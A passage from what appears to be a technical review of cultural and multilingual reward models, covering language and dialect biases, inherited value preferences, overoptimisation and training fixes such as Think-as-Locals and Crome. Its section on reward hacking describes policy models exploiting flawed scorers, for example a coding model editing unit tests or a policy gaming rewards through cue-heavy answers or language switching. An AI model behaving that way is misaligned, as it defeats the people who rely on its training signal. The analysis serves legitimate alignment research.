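Zhou and colleagues propose that reward models give higher scores when they are uncertain. They measured uncertainty by the probability the underlying language model assigned to each answer, with lower probability meaning more uncertainty. Languages with less probable answers got higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81 when the reward models were pooled and 0.35 to 0.67 for individual models. But within a single language the relation was inconsistent, and on chat questions the less probable answers usually scored lower. Uncertainty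 may therefore help explain differences between languages, but it doesn't explain how a model scores individual answers.

### Shifts in level and losses of accuracy

Adding the same bonus to every answer in a language leaves the rankings within that language unchanged, as did the uniform penalty for Spanish in the tipping example. The bonus matters when someone compares answers in different languages or applies one threshold to all of them. Zhou and colleagues set a threshold at the median score and counted how many answers in each language passed. On difficult chat questions, the gap in pass rates between the most and least accepted languages reached 43 percentage points.

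On safety questions, the Llama-based Skywork model ranked 93% of the English pairs and 87% of the Ukrainian pairs correctly, but it scored 23% of the rejected answers above the acceptance threshold in English and 67% in Ukrainian. One question was why free speech leads to hate speech. In both languages, the model gave a higher score to the answer that challenged this premise. But the answer that accepted the premise scored −4.51 in English, below the threshold, and 3.57 in Ukrainian, above it.

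Zhou and colleagues say that evaluators can reach more than 90% accuracy and still show such gaps, though the eight evaluators in their table have average accuracies from 80% to 91%. The point about thresholds doesn't depend on the exact figure.

Subtracting each language's average from its scores, which is equivalent to setting a separate threshold for each language, reduced the average gap from 33.4 to 11.6 percentage points. This correction can't remove the rest, because languages also differ in how widely their scores spread, and translation raises or lowers some answers' scores more than others. These differences between answers accounted for 18.8% of the variance that remained after the correction.

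The correction also requires software to identify the language. Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content inside an English frame, and a standard tool classified 44% of these mixed prompts as English. When they applied the English threshold, 75% passed instead of the intended 50%.

They also warn that a policy model could learn to get higher rewards by switching to a language that the reward model scores generously. Their data can't show this, because the question and answer changed language together. A policy model that switched only the language of its answer would receive the mismatch penalty, which could easily exceed the bonus.

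A constant shift can't lower accuracy within a language, so a drop in accuracy points to a separate problem. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *M-RewardBench*, measured such drops by translating the English benchmark RewardBench into 23 languages. They used Google Translate, then had people check the translations and removed items with serious errors or concepts specific to English. (Zhou and colleagues, who used this benchmark, describe it as professionally translated by people.)

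Generative reward models scored 3% lower on average than in English, and classifier-based ones more than 8% lower. GPT-4 Turbo scored between 81.9% and 85.2% in every language, while URM, a classifier-based model built on Llama, ranged from 79.8% in Spanish to 64.0% in Hebrew. URM's accuracy on general chat was almost 21 points lower than in English. The ten best models dropped least on reasoning questions, by 2.3 points on average.

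Gureja and colleagues also checked whether each model preferred the same answer to an item in English and in translation. None always did. Gemma 2 9B was more accurate on average than Llama 3 70B (76.6% against 71.8%), but Llama 3 70B changed its choices less often. It therefore repeated more of its English errors in other languages, and these repeated errors would raise its score on a measure of agreement alone.

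Some of the lost accuracy comes from the translations, since models did better on higher-quality translations. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are old. The benchmark also measures little about culture, because its questions were translated from English and the filtering removed concepts that don't carry over well to other languages. CARB does test culture. Its top model, Qwen3-235B, reached 83.4% on German culture and 71.5% on English-speaking cultures, but the items differ, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of language.

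Despite these losses, a reward model for one language can be useful in another. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) used a reward model for one language to improve a chatbot or summariser in a different one. This sometimes worked better than using a reward model for the target language, according to both human and automatic judges.

This is possible partly because of how the scores are used. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024) translated 10,000 prompts, had a language model write four answers to each, and trained it to prefer the highest-scored answer to the lowest-scored one. If all four answers are in the same language, any constant bonus for that language cancels, and the reward model only needs to rank them well. But ranking summaries or chat answers is a different skill from knowing whether people tip in China, so successful transfer doesn't show that cultural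 judgement transfers too.

### Dialect

Researchers can test the effect of dialect while keeping the language, the country and most of the words the same. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared mainstream American English with African American Language (AAL), a variety spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada. They used software rules to convert 1,843 pairs of answers from RewardBench, along with their prompts, into AAL, then tested 17 reward models on both versions.

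All 17 reward models were less accurate on the African American Language (AAL) version, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. For example, when a prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone, one model preferred the refusal in mainstream English but the answer "1234" in AAL. Both answers in each comparison were in the same dialect, so a constant penalty for AAL would not have changed which one scored higher. The drop in accuracy therefore means that the models were worse at distinguishing good answers from bad ones in AAL.

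The evidence on score levels is less clear. On the converted texts, every model scored the mainstream version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. Mire and colleagues also tested 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, mostly tweets in AAL with mainstream translations. On these pairs, 11 of the 17 models scored the AAL version higher, nine of them by a statistically significant margin.

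In both tests, most models gave the lower score to the translated text, which was the AAL version in the converted benchmark and usually the mainstream version in the human-written pairs. Part of the apparent dialect effect may therefore be a penalty for awkward rewriting. AAL speakers who checked some of the conversion rules in an earlier study rated the results 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. The double rewriting described earlier, which converts each text into the other dialect and back, could separate the effect of dialect from that of rewriting.

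The human-written pairs contained no prompts, so the models scored isolated tweets, which developers don't train them to do. The drop in accuracy on prompts with answers is therefore the more dependable result, although the unnatural conversions may have contributed to that drop too.

Mire and colleagues also report that reward models steer conversations towards mainstream English even when the user writes in AAL. For languages, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that replies in the user's own language score higher. It isn't obvious which dialect a reward model should favour when the user writes in AAL, because some speakers may want replies in their own dialect and others may find it patronising when a chatbot imitates them. Mire and colleagues leave this question to future work with AAL speakers.

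### Values inherited from the underlying model

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so it may keep some of that model's tendencies. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for such tendencies in ten leading reward models based on Llama or Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer.

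In an earlier study with this method, a Gemma-based reward model ranked variants of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one ranked "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

To test for a general pattern, Christian and colleagues used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "capability", concern individual goals. Communion words, such as "friends" and "relationships", concern ties with others. The test used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The effect size was about 0.4 standard deviations. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, so the difference between the models does not just reflect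 greater familiarity with certain words.

The same difference appeared in the language models before any reward training. For each possible answer, Christian and colleagues compared the probability p that Gemma assigns to it with Llama's probability q:

½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

The logarithms show which model favours the word, and multiplying by the average probability keeps words that neither model would use from dominating. If Gemma gives a word a probability of 0.1 and Llama gives it 0.4, the value is 0.25 × ln 4 ≈ 0.35. In a comparison of two small models, "Freedom" had the highest value, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

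Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. This isolated the effect of the underlying model, which Zhang and colleagues could not do by comparing finished models. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, then levelled off without closing. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 to reduce the gap substantially. Reward models based on Qwen leaned even further towards communion than those based on Gemma, and 100,000 pairs did not close that gap.

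A large gap also remained in a pair of models from the GRM series after more than 630,000 comparisons. The series uses a training method designed to preserve the original language model's abilities, and this method may have preserved its values too. Two of the five reward models in Zhang and colleagues' consistency test are from this series.

A reward model's preference for "Freedom" over "Love" is harder to call a spurious correlation than a preference for Chinese over Spanish. A translated answer makes the same claim as the original, so bilingual readers can say whether the change of language gives them a reason to prefer either version. Freedom and love differ in content, and people do count such values as reasons to prefer one answer to another. There is also no correct ranking of values that a reward model should reproduce, and no good argument for scoring them all equally.

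The weight a reward model gives each value should come from the people whose preferences it represents, but part of it depends on which language model the developer happened to choose. This is closer to a wrong weight on an intended feature than to reliance on a spurious one. Detecting it requires comparing the model with the population. Researchers could name different countries in the question and check whether the model's ranking of values changes in line with survey answers from those countries. If a Llama-based model leaned towards agency equally for every country, it would be reproducing its own tendency, even where that tendency matched local opinion.

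An inherited preference can also distort the test for spurious features. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the content edit changes the answer from collectivist to individualist, which is close to the contrast between communion and agency. Suppose two reward models encode Chinese customs equally well, and this lowers the altered answer's score by 4 points in each. A preference for communion adds 1.5 points to the drop in the Gemma-based model, and a preference for agency subtracts 1.5 points from it in the Llama-based one, so the content effects are 5.5 and 2.5 points. If answering in Spanish lowers the score by 3 points in both models, the Gemma-based one passes the comparative test and the Llama-based one fails, although they encode the customs equally well and have the same language bias.

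Christian and colleagues worked mostly with one-word answers, so the size of this distortion in full paragraphs is unknown. Including items whose correct answer is the more individualist one would reveal the distortion, because the two models' advantages would swap on those items.

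## Is reliance on surface cues a form of reward hacking, and does it harm the trained model?

Zhang and colleagues call it "a form of reward hacking" when a reward model's scores depend mainly on spurious features. But in the same appendix, they define reward hacking as an agent exploiting weaknesses in a reward function. That definition doesn't fit this case, because the reward model supplies the reward and isn't the agent.

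Their examples mix flawed scorers with the exploitation of flawed scorers. A coding model that edits the unit tests instead of fixing the program is exploiting a flawed scorer. An image classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background is flawed, but nobody is trying to get a high score from it.

Like the classifier, a reward model that overrates the word "Chinese" does no harm until someone uses its scores to choose answers or train a model. The amount of harm then depends on how strongly they optimise for those scores and which answers the policy model can produce.

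### How optimisation turns a flaw into an error

Suppose a policy model gives three kinds of answer to the tipping question:

- 50% are wrong and plainly worded. The reward model scores them 0.
- 45% are correct and plainly worded. They score 2.
- 5% are wrong but mention China in every sentence. They score 3.

Best-of-N selection returns a label-heavy answer whenever at least one of the N candidates is label-heavy, which has probability 1 − 0.95^N. It returns a correct answer when no candidate is label-heavy and at least one is correct, which has probability 0.95^N − 0.5^N.

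| N | Chance that the returned answer is correct | Average score of the returned answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 1.05 |
| 4 | 75% | 2.06 |
| 16 | 44% | 2.56 |
| 64 | 4% | 2.96 |

The reward model is the same in every row. With four candidates, it is useful because it usually finds a correct answer and the set rarely includes a label-heavy one. With 64, it almost always selects a false statement, even though the average score keeps rising.

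The flaw does the most damage when the cue and the error occur together. If the policy model never wrote label-heavy answers, best-of-16 would return a correct answer more than 99.9% of the time. If the label were equally common in correct and wrong answers and always added 3 points, best-of-16 would return a correct answer 75% of the time, and best-of-64 would do so 80% of the time.

Reinforcement learning can create that situation. Each time a label-heavy answer scores above its group's average, training makes such answers more likely. A 5% share can therefore grow until most answers have the cue and the policy model has learned to exploit the flaw.

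A benchmark may not reveal this danger. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during reinforcement learning the reward model scores only what the current policy model writes. The reward model's accuracy on a benchmark's answers may be misleading if the policy model's answers are very different.

### Overoptimisation

The rise and fall in the table is called overoptimisation. The standard source is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Measuring true quality with human judges would have taken a very large number of ratings, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model instead. They trained other reward models, the proxies, on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored them with the gold model. Under both best-of-N and reinforcement learning, the gold score eventually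 fell as optimisation against the proxy increased.

For reinforcement learning, a simple formula fits the gold score:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's answers have moved from the original model's. The constants α and β depend on the sizes of the proxy and its training data. The gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to its starting level of zero at e ≈ 2.72 times that distance. With α = 2 and β = 1, it peaks at d ≈ 2.7 and returns to zero at d ≈ 7.4.

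*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found a similar curve in methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's comparisons as a proxy for true quality. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length did not fix the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Removing one known cue is therefore not guaranteed to prevent overoptimisation.

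*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as a regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. To show overoptimisation, researchers need to measure both the score being optimised and the quality it is supposed to represent.

### Do better CARB scores lead to better trained models?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a reward model's CARB score predicts how well it improves a policy model on cultural tasks. They used M-RewardBench, the translated general-purpose benchmark, for comparison.

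In the best-of-N experiment, 20 reward models each chose among 16 answers from four policy models. The tasks were BLEnD, which covers everyday life in different cultures; OMGEval, a set of open-ended multilingual questions; and INCLUDE, which tests regional knowledge. GPT-4o rated the BLEnD and OMGEval answers from 1 to 10, and its ratings correlated at 0.93 with those of native annotators.

They then compared each benchmark's ranking of the reward models with the ranking by task results, using the Spearman rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones). Over the 12 combinations of policy model and task, the correlation ranged from 0.34 to 0.83 for CARB, with an average of 0.66, and from 0.02 to 0.41 for M-RewardBench, with an average of 0.27.

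The paper prints the task rankings for this comparison twice, once beside the CARB ranking and once beside the M-RewardBench ranking. The two versions cover the same reward models, policy models and tasks, so they should be identical, but they differ almost everywhere. With Gemma 2 9B as the policy model, for example, the reward model RAMO-Llama3.1-8B ranks third on BLEnD in one table and sixteenth in the other. The paper's description of the tables doesn't explain the difference.

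The choice of table decides which benchmark looks better. These are the average correlations when both benchmarks are compared with the same task rankings:

| Task rankings used | CARB | M-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Those printed beside CARB | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Those printed beside M-RewardBench | 0.16 | 0.27 |

The published comparison uses CARB's figure from the first row and M-RewardBench's from the second. If the first set of rankings is right, CARB still predicts better than M-RewardBench, but by much less than the paper reports, and if the second is right, CARB predicts worse.

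The M-RewardBench ranking also looks doubtful. It puts INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B sixteenth of 20, but elsewhere the paper reports a score of 90.4% for this model on three of the benchmark's languages, slightly higher than the top-ranked model. Until someone corrects the tables, the best-of-N results are weak evidence for CARB's advantage.

The reinforcement learning experiment is stronger evidence. It used each of 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on 15,000 prompts in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. A linear relation with the reward models' CARB scores accounted for more than 60% of the variation in results (r² above 0.6), compared with less than 10% for their M-RewardBench scores (r² below 0.1).

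This table has an error too, since it lists ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 twice with different results. The table is otherwise alphabetical and the second entry stands between names beginning with L and R, so it probably belongs to another model. Its M-RewardBench accuracy is 31%, far below the 50% that guessing would give on pairs, while the next-lowest figure is 60%. This one row explains most of M-RewardBench's poor result:

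| Rows included | CARB, r² for BLEnD / OMGEval | M-RewardBench, r² for BLEnD / OMGEval |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.68 / 0.65 | 0.02 / 0.04 |
| Without the second ArmoRM row | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.35 / 0.23 |

CARB remains the better predictor without that row. Its advantage isn't due only to a few very weak reward models either, since r² for BLEnD is still 0.51 without the three models that scored lowest on CARB. M-RewardBench would also have misled a developer in individual cases. It rates Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B above Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2, 88.5% to 83.8%, but the policy models trained with them scored 4.07 and 7.97 respectively on OMGEval. CARB ranks the two reward models in the opposite order.

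Reward models with equal CARB scores can still train very different policy models. BTRM and Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 both score 61.8%, but the policy models they trained scored 3.88 and 4.98 on BLEnD, possibly because the second reward model comes from the same Llama 3.1 family as the policy model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that the match between reward model and policy model matters alongside benchmark accuracy. Among eight strong reward models that it classes as well matched, scores on its benchmark ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, but results after reinforcement learning ranged only from 59.5 to 60.7. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score had the best result after reinforcement learning.

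### Accuracy is not the same as resistance to cues

These correlations show that reward models which pick the right cultural answer more often tend to produce better policy models. They do not test whether reliance on surface cues harms the trained model. A reward model built on a more capable language model may contain more information about customs and also be less affected by cues, so the additional information alone could explain the results.

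In Zhang and colleagues' test with edited answers, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B reacted more to altered cultural content than to surface cues, while GRM-Llama3-8B did the opposite. They also used both reward models in their reinforcement learning experiment. If reliance on surface cues did great harm, GRM-Llama3-8B should have trained a clearly worse policy model. The two policy models scored 4.41 and 4.39 on BLEnD, and 6.42 and 6.14 on OMGEval. Two reward models can't settle the matter, but these results show little sign of a large effect.

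A proper test would run the edits on all 17 reward models and check whether sensitivity to cues predicts the results among models with similar CARB accuracy. With 17 models, it could detect only a strong relation.

The closest evidence concerns general rather than cultural preferences. *R-Align* (2026) studied generative reward models that explain their verdicts, and scored them in two ways on HelpSteer3, a set of human preference data. Accuracy, which counts correct verdicts, correlated only weakly with the performance of the policy models they trained (r = 0.366). A stricter score, which also requires the reasoning to be logically consistent, correlated strongly (r = 0.947). Part of this difference arises because the accuracies varied little, all lying between 73% and 76%. The result still suggests that verdicts reached for bad reasons give a worse training signal, but it doesn't show that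 cultural labels or the language of an answer are among the bad reasons that matter.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a result closer to CARB's. Its benchmark of individual users' preferences correlated better than other benchmarks with results after best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning. This supports testing a reward model on the kind of judgement it will make, but the finding doesn't address particular cues either.

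### What happened in the cultural training run

Zhang and colleagues also looked for reward hacking directly. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a generative reward model to train the Tülu 3 policy model for 250 steps, with BLEnD as the validation set. The reward on the training prompts rose until about step 100 and then fell steeply. The validation reward fell too and stayed below the training reward throughout. Entropy, which measures how random the policy model's word choices are, dropped at first and then climbed from about step 50.

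They interpret this as three phases. The policy model first learns the intended cultural behaviour, then learns that simple, repetitive or random answers also earn reward, and finally stops producing the intended behaviour.

The falling training reward contradicts this account. If the policy model had found an easy way to get high scores from the judge, its reward should have stayed high or risen, as in the best-of-N example, where the average score rose in every row. Instead, the reward fell as the answers became more random, which should not have happened if random answers were enough to earn a high reward.

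In the version of the algorithm that the paper writes out for another experiment, the penalty for drifting from the original model is separate from the reward. If the plotted reward nevertheless includes that penalty, the judge's own score could have risen while the total fell, and the interpretation could still be right.

Unstable training fits the curves better. Group Relative Policy Optimization rescales the scores within each group, so tiny differences can have a large effect. Scores of 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1 become about −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41, and so do scores of 1, 1 and 10. If a small judge can't tell good cultural answers apart and its scores vary at random, training amplifies the noise. The policy model would then become more random and get lower scores from the judge, as the curves show.

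Another possibility is overfitting, in which the policy model adapts too closely to its training prompts. One pass through 15,000 prompts in batches of 256 takes about 59 steps, so 250 steps would be more than four passes, but according to the paper, its standard set-up makes only one. The figures roughly agree if each batch holds 256 sampled answers, for example four answers to each of 64 prompts. In any case, overfitting would explain a gap between training and validation better than a fall in both.

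The run also lacks an independent measure of quality. The paper calls the validation reward unbiased, but a score from the same judge on new questions would have the same flaws. GPT-4o had already rated BLEnD answers in the main experiments, and collecting the same ratings at regular intervals during the run would have shown whether the judge's reward diverged from true quality.

Even a clear case of reward hacking would not have shown that surface cues caused it. To test that, researchers would need to track how often the policy model's answers contain explicit cultural labels or switch language during training, and compare this run with a second one that uses a similarly accurate judge that reacts less to those cues. If the cues became more common and independent ratings fell only in the first run, there would be much stronger evidence that surface cues harm the trained model.

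## Which training methods tie scores to the intended criteria?

Zhang and colleagues propose Think-as-Locals, a training method meant to make generative reward models rely less on spurious cues. The model has to write down criteria for a good answer before it gives a verdict, and training rewards both the verdict and the text that leads to it. Methods from research on general chat instead add comparisons to the training data or remove a cue from the reward model's internal representation.

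### Rewarding the criteria as well as the verdict

In Think-as-Locals, the judge reads a question and two answers. Its instructions set out four steps:

1. Classify the task as reasoning (such as mathematics or code) or as chat, which includes questions of cultural sensitivity.
2. For a chat task, list the criteria for a good answer, give each one a weight and justify the choice.
3. Compare the two answers on those criteria, quoting or paraphrasing them.
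4. Finish with the letter of the better answer.

The criteria should be ones a person from the culture might apply. Zhang and colleagues give the examples of politeness in Japan and directness in the United States.

Training uses two rewards. Let z be everything the judge writes before its verdict, ĵ the verdict it gives and j the correct one.

correctness reward = +1 if ĵ = j, and −1 otherwise

criteria reward = (1/|j|) × Σ [log p(jₜ | question, answers, z) − log p(jₜ | question, answers)]

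The sum is over the tokens (words or word fragments) of the correct verdict, and |j| is the number of tokens. The criteria reward measures how much more probable the correct verdict becomes after the judge has written its reasoning.

In the tipping question, A is the correct answer and B is the wrong one. Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 40% when it must answer immediately. The table shows three invented pieces of reasoning, with the two rewards for each added together. The last column shows the totals after Group Relative Policy Optimization rescales them within the group.

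| Reasoning | Probability of A afterwards | Verdict | Correctness reward | Criteria reward | Total | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks what each answer claims about tips | 90% | A | +1 | ln(0.9/0.4) ≈ 0.81 | 1.81 | 0.89 |
| Stays vague | 50% | A | +1 | ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.22 | 1.22 | 0.51 |
| Favours the warmer answer | 20% | B | −1 | ln(0.2/0.4) ≈ −0.69 | −1.69 | −1.40 |

With the correctness reward alone, the first two would both get 0.71. The criteria reward distinguishes reasoning that supports the verdict from reasoning followed by a verdict that was correct by luck.

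When every attempt reaches the correct verdict, the correctness rewards are equal and cancel out, so the criteria reward alone determines what the judge learns. If the group contained only the first two attempts, rescaling would turn their totals of 1.81 and 1.22 into +1 and −1, and training would discourage the vague second attempt as strongly as it encouraged the first.

In an ablation, Zhang and colleagues removed one reward at a time. Accuracy fell most without the correctness reward. Without the criteria reward, the judge's wording became more random and the length of its answers more erratic, so this reward seems to help mainly by stabilising training.

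### How much of the gain comes from the data?

The results on CARB look impressive. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of each benchmark. M-RewardBench is the translated general-purpose benchmark.

| Judge | CARB | M-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 62.6 | 77.1 |
| The same model with Think-as-Locals | 78.8 | 80.4 |
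| RM-R1 (7B), as released | 54.6 | 77.8 |
| RM-R1 (7B), retrained on the same data | 75.5 | 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, untrained | 71.4 | 86.0 |
| The same model with Think-as-Locals | 84.3 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 76.0 | 92.3 |

A 7-billion-parameter judge thus overtakes one more than 30 times its size on cultural questions, though not on general ones.

The training data can explain about four fifths of Think-as-Locals' improvement on CARB, because a different method gained that much from the same data. RM-R1 (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) is another judge that reasons before giving its verdict. As released, it did worse on CARB than the untrained Qwen model. When Zhang and colleagues retrained it on their own data, its accuracy rose by 20.9 points, to 12.9 points above the untrained Qwen model. Think-as-Locals was 16.2 points above that model.

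The remaining 3.3 points are probably not due to chance in which questions CARB includes. With about 2,600 questions in the three languages, the standard error of the difference is roughly 1.2 points, although this ignores variation between training runs. The advantage is 4.4 points in Arabic and 4.2 in Japanese, but only 1.1 in Chinese, which is too small to distinguish from chance. On the Chinese part of M-RewardBench, the retrained RM-R1 is ahead by 1.2 points.

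Of the 34,652 training examples, 15,459 come from cultural preference data that Zhang and colleagues curated, including items they had reserved while building CARB. If those items came from the same procedure as the test items, a judge could gain accuracy by recognising a trace that the procedure leaves in the wording of wrong answers, which would itself be a spurious cue. The much smaller gain on M-RewardBench, 3.3 points for the 7B model, fits this explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that the judge learned about culture from the cultural data. A test set written by people from each country, without a language model, would show which explanation is right.

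The size of the improvement also depends on the starting model. With the same set-up, CARB accuracy rose by 16.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B, which is the headline figure, but by only 8.7 for Gemma 2 9B, 7.2 for Llama 3.1 8B and 6.5 for Mistral 7B. After training, the Llama judge reached 49.9%, still well below the Qwen judge before training.

Two comparisons are missing. A classifier-based reward model trained on the same examples would show whether the judge needs to reason. A version of the judge trained without the reserved items would show how much those items contribute.

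### Do the written criteria decide the verdict?

A judge can become more accurate without relying less on surface cues, so Zhang and colleagues repeated their test with edited answers. They compared the original model, the trained model without its written criteria, and the trained model with them. Training alone increased the effect of content and reduced the effect of the cues. With the written criteria, the effect of the cues fell sharply and content became the main influence.

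This is the most direct evidence that any training method reduces reliance on cultural surface cues. But the test measures the probability that the model assigns to an answer's text, while in use the judge reads two answers and picks one. Zhang and colleagues compared judgements based on this probability with the judge's ordinary verdicts on 400 samples from each benchmark. The rank correlations on CARB ranged from 0.53 for values to 0.69 for customs, so the measure is informative but far from equivalent to a verdict. A more convincing test would count how often the verdict flips when someone adds "Chinese" to the wrong answer or translates the right one.

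A judge can get a high criteria reward by firmly stating the correct verdict, even if its criteria were not the grounds for that verdict, because z contains the comparison of the two answers as well as the criteria. Once the judge has written that answer A is right and answer B is wrong, the letter A is almost certain to follow, whatever the criteria were. Suppose another attempt at the tipping question lists only relevance and completeness as criteria, then states flatly that A is correct. If this raises the probability of A to 99%, the criteria reward is ln(0.99/0.4) ≈ 0.91, which is more than the 0.81 for the careful attempt in the table.

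The printed case study has this weakness. It uses the Chinese etiquette question on which the untrained Qwen judge preferred the answer that guests come slightly late. The trained judge weights accuracy at 60%, relevance at 30% and completeness at 10%, and picks the answer that guests are punctual. It finds both answers relevant and complete, so accuracy decides the case, and any positive weight on accuracy would have led to the same verdict. That verdict matches the benchmark, but the three criteria include no Chinese custom and would suit a factual question about any country. The local knowledge appears only in the comparison, where the judge simply asserts that guests are expected to be on time.

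Researchers could test the connection by intervening on the text:

- Keep the criteria, delete the comparison and see how much the probability of the correct verdict changes.
- Replace the criteria with ones from an unrelated question. If the verdict and the comparison stay the same, the criteria did little work.
- Edit a cue in one answer. If the verdict flips while the written criteria never mention the cue, they leave out part of the judge's real grounds.

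Written criteria can be useful even if they fail some of these tests. Writing them may help the judge draw on relevant knowledge, and a person from the culture can read them and object. Such a reader can catch bad criteria, such as rewarding warmth when the question is whether to open a present in front of colleagues, but can't catch a cue that affects the score without appearing in the criteria.

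### Adding comparisons that separate content from style

For classifier-based reward models, which write nothing, a developer can try to get the same result through the choice of training pairs. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, from June 2025, calls its version Crome. The two targets described earlier, a probability near 1 for a difference in content and about 0.5 for a difference in style, become training data in the following way:

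1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments, names the attributes that make an answer good, such as accuracy or relevance.
2. It rewrites answers along one attribute at a time. It makes a good answer worse, or a poor one better, and the direction of the change supplies the label.
3. Pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, go under a new and unrelated question with the label "tie".
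4. An ordinary reward model scores the new pairs, and training keeps those on which it is uncertain or wrong.

The unusual third step deals with the side effects of rewriting. Suppose a rewrite of answer A replaces the true claim about tipping with a false one and also shortens the text. A reward model takes off 5 points for the false claim and 1.5 for the lost length, so the original leads by 6.5. The label correctly marks the original as better, but the model could match that label through length alone. The third step therefore pairs both versions with an unrelated question, such as "How do I change a bicycle tyre?", and labels them a tie. Neither version helps with that question, so the claim about tipping should no longer count. If the original still leads by 1.5 points, the lead comes from length, and the tie label trains the model to remove it.

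For a tied pair with a score difference of Δ, the loss is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

The loss on a tied pair is smallest when the score difference Δ is 0, where it equals ln 2 ≈ 0.69. It rises to 0.95 at Δ = 1.5 and 1.55 at Δ = 3. Because the loss penalises the difference whatever feature produced it, nobody has to identify length as the cue.

The trick works only if the model treats length the same way under both questions. A flexible model could instead learn to satisfy every tie by ignoring length only when an answer is off topic, while still rewarding it in relevant answers, where the bias matters. Only a test on relevant questions can rule this out.

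Such tests exist for general preferences. The experiments trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and used RRM as the main rival. RRM, which Liu, Xiong and colleagues published at ICLR 2025, re-pairs answers across prompts, so that a reward model also sees answers beside questions they were not written for. The idea is that a polished answer to another question should earn nothing for its polish. These are the RewardBench accuracies for classifier-based reward models built on Gemma 2 9B:

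| Training | Average | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 79.1% | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| RRM | 83.5% | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| Crome | 85.5% | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

Crome beat RRM on safety in all six comparisons, which covered three starting models and two types of reward model, by 6.5 to 12.4 points. On difficult chat, it lost three of the six. RRM is simpler because it needs no rewriting, and in this table its average gain is more than two thirds of Crome's. However, RRM's re-pairing has a limit for cultural questions. A reward model can tell an answer about tipping in China from one about trains in Japan by topic alone, so it still has to learn from the original pairs whether the claim about tipping is true.

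Crome also did better on a reconstruction of reWordBench, the benchmark of edited inputs. In the version that compares two answers directly, it was more accurate than its rivals under 21 of 23 edits. Its accuracy fell by 19.8% relative to the unedited questions, compared with 21.5% for RRM. These drops are similar, so most of Crome's advantage on edited inputs comes from higher accuracy overall.

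In a best-of-N test, GPT-4 compared the answers that Crome and an ordinary reward model had selected from N candidates for each of 2,985 prompts. Crome's answer won 28% of the comparisons and lost 14% with N = 4, and won 45% and lost 22% with N = 32. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* presents gains at large N as evidence of robustness to rare cues. That interpretation calls for some care, because ties fell from 58% to 33% and Crome won 67% of the comparisons that had a winner at both values of N. With more candidates, the two reward models disagreed more often, but Crome was no more likely to win a disagreement.

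According to the paper's theorem, the error in the learned reward depends mainly on the number of intended attributes and only logarithmically on the number of spurious ones. The proof assumes that rewrites are perfect and that spurious attributes don't change in response to the intended ones. The second assumption excludes cases like the shorter rewrite above, which the ties under unrelated questions are meant to handle. The support for using these ties is therefore experimental, and all variants with tied pairs did better than a version without them.

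Crome's greatest weakness for cultural preferences is its reliance on a language model in the first two steps. If that model has wrongly learned that tips are welcome in China, it will turn answer A into answer B and label the false version as an improvement. A check by the same model would repeat the mistake. Replacing Gemini with the open model Gemma 3 27B lowered average RewardBench accuracy from 87.8% to 85.2% in the direct-comparison version, still ahead of RRM's 82.5%. So the method doesn't need the strongest available model for general questions. The experiments don't include customs that few texts describe, which are a harder test.

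### Removing the cue from the representation

A developer who already knows the cue can try to delete it from the information that the reward model receives. Ng and colleagues (October 2025) do this with a guarantee. Their method, CARD, compresses each prompt and answer into two groups of numbers, one that may depend on the cue and one that should be statistically independent of it. The reward model then sees only the second group. Training the compression minimises three quantities together:

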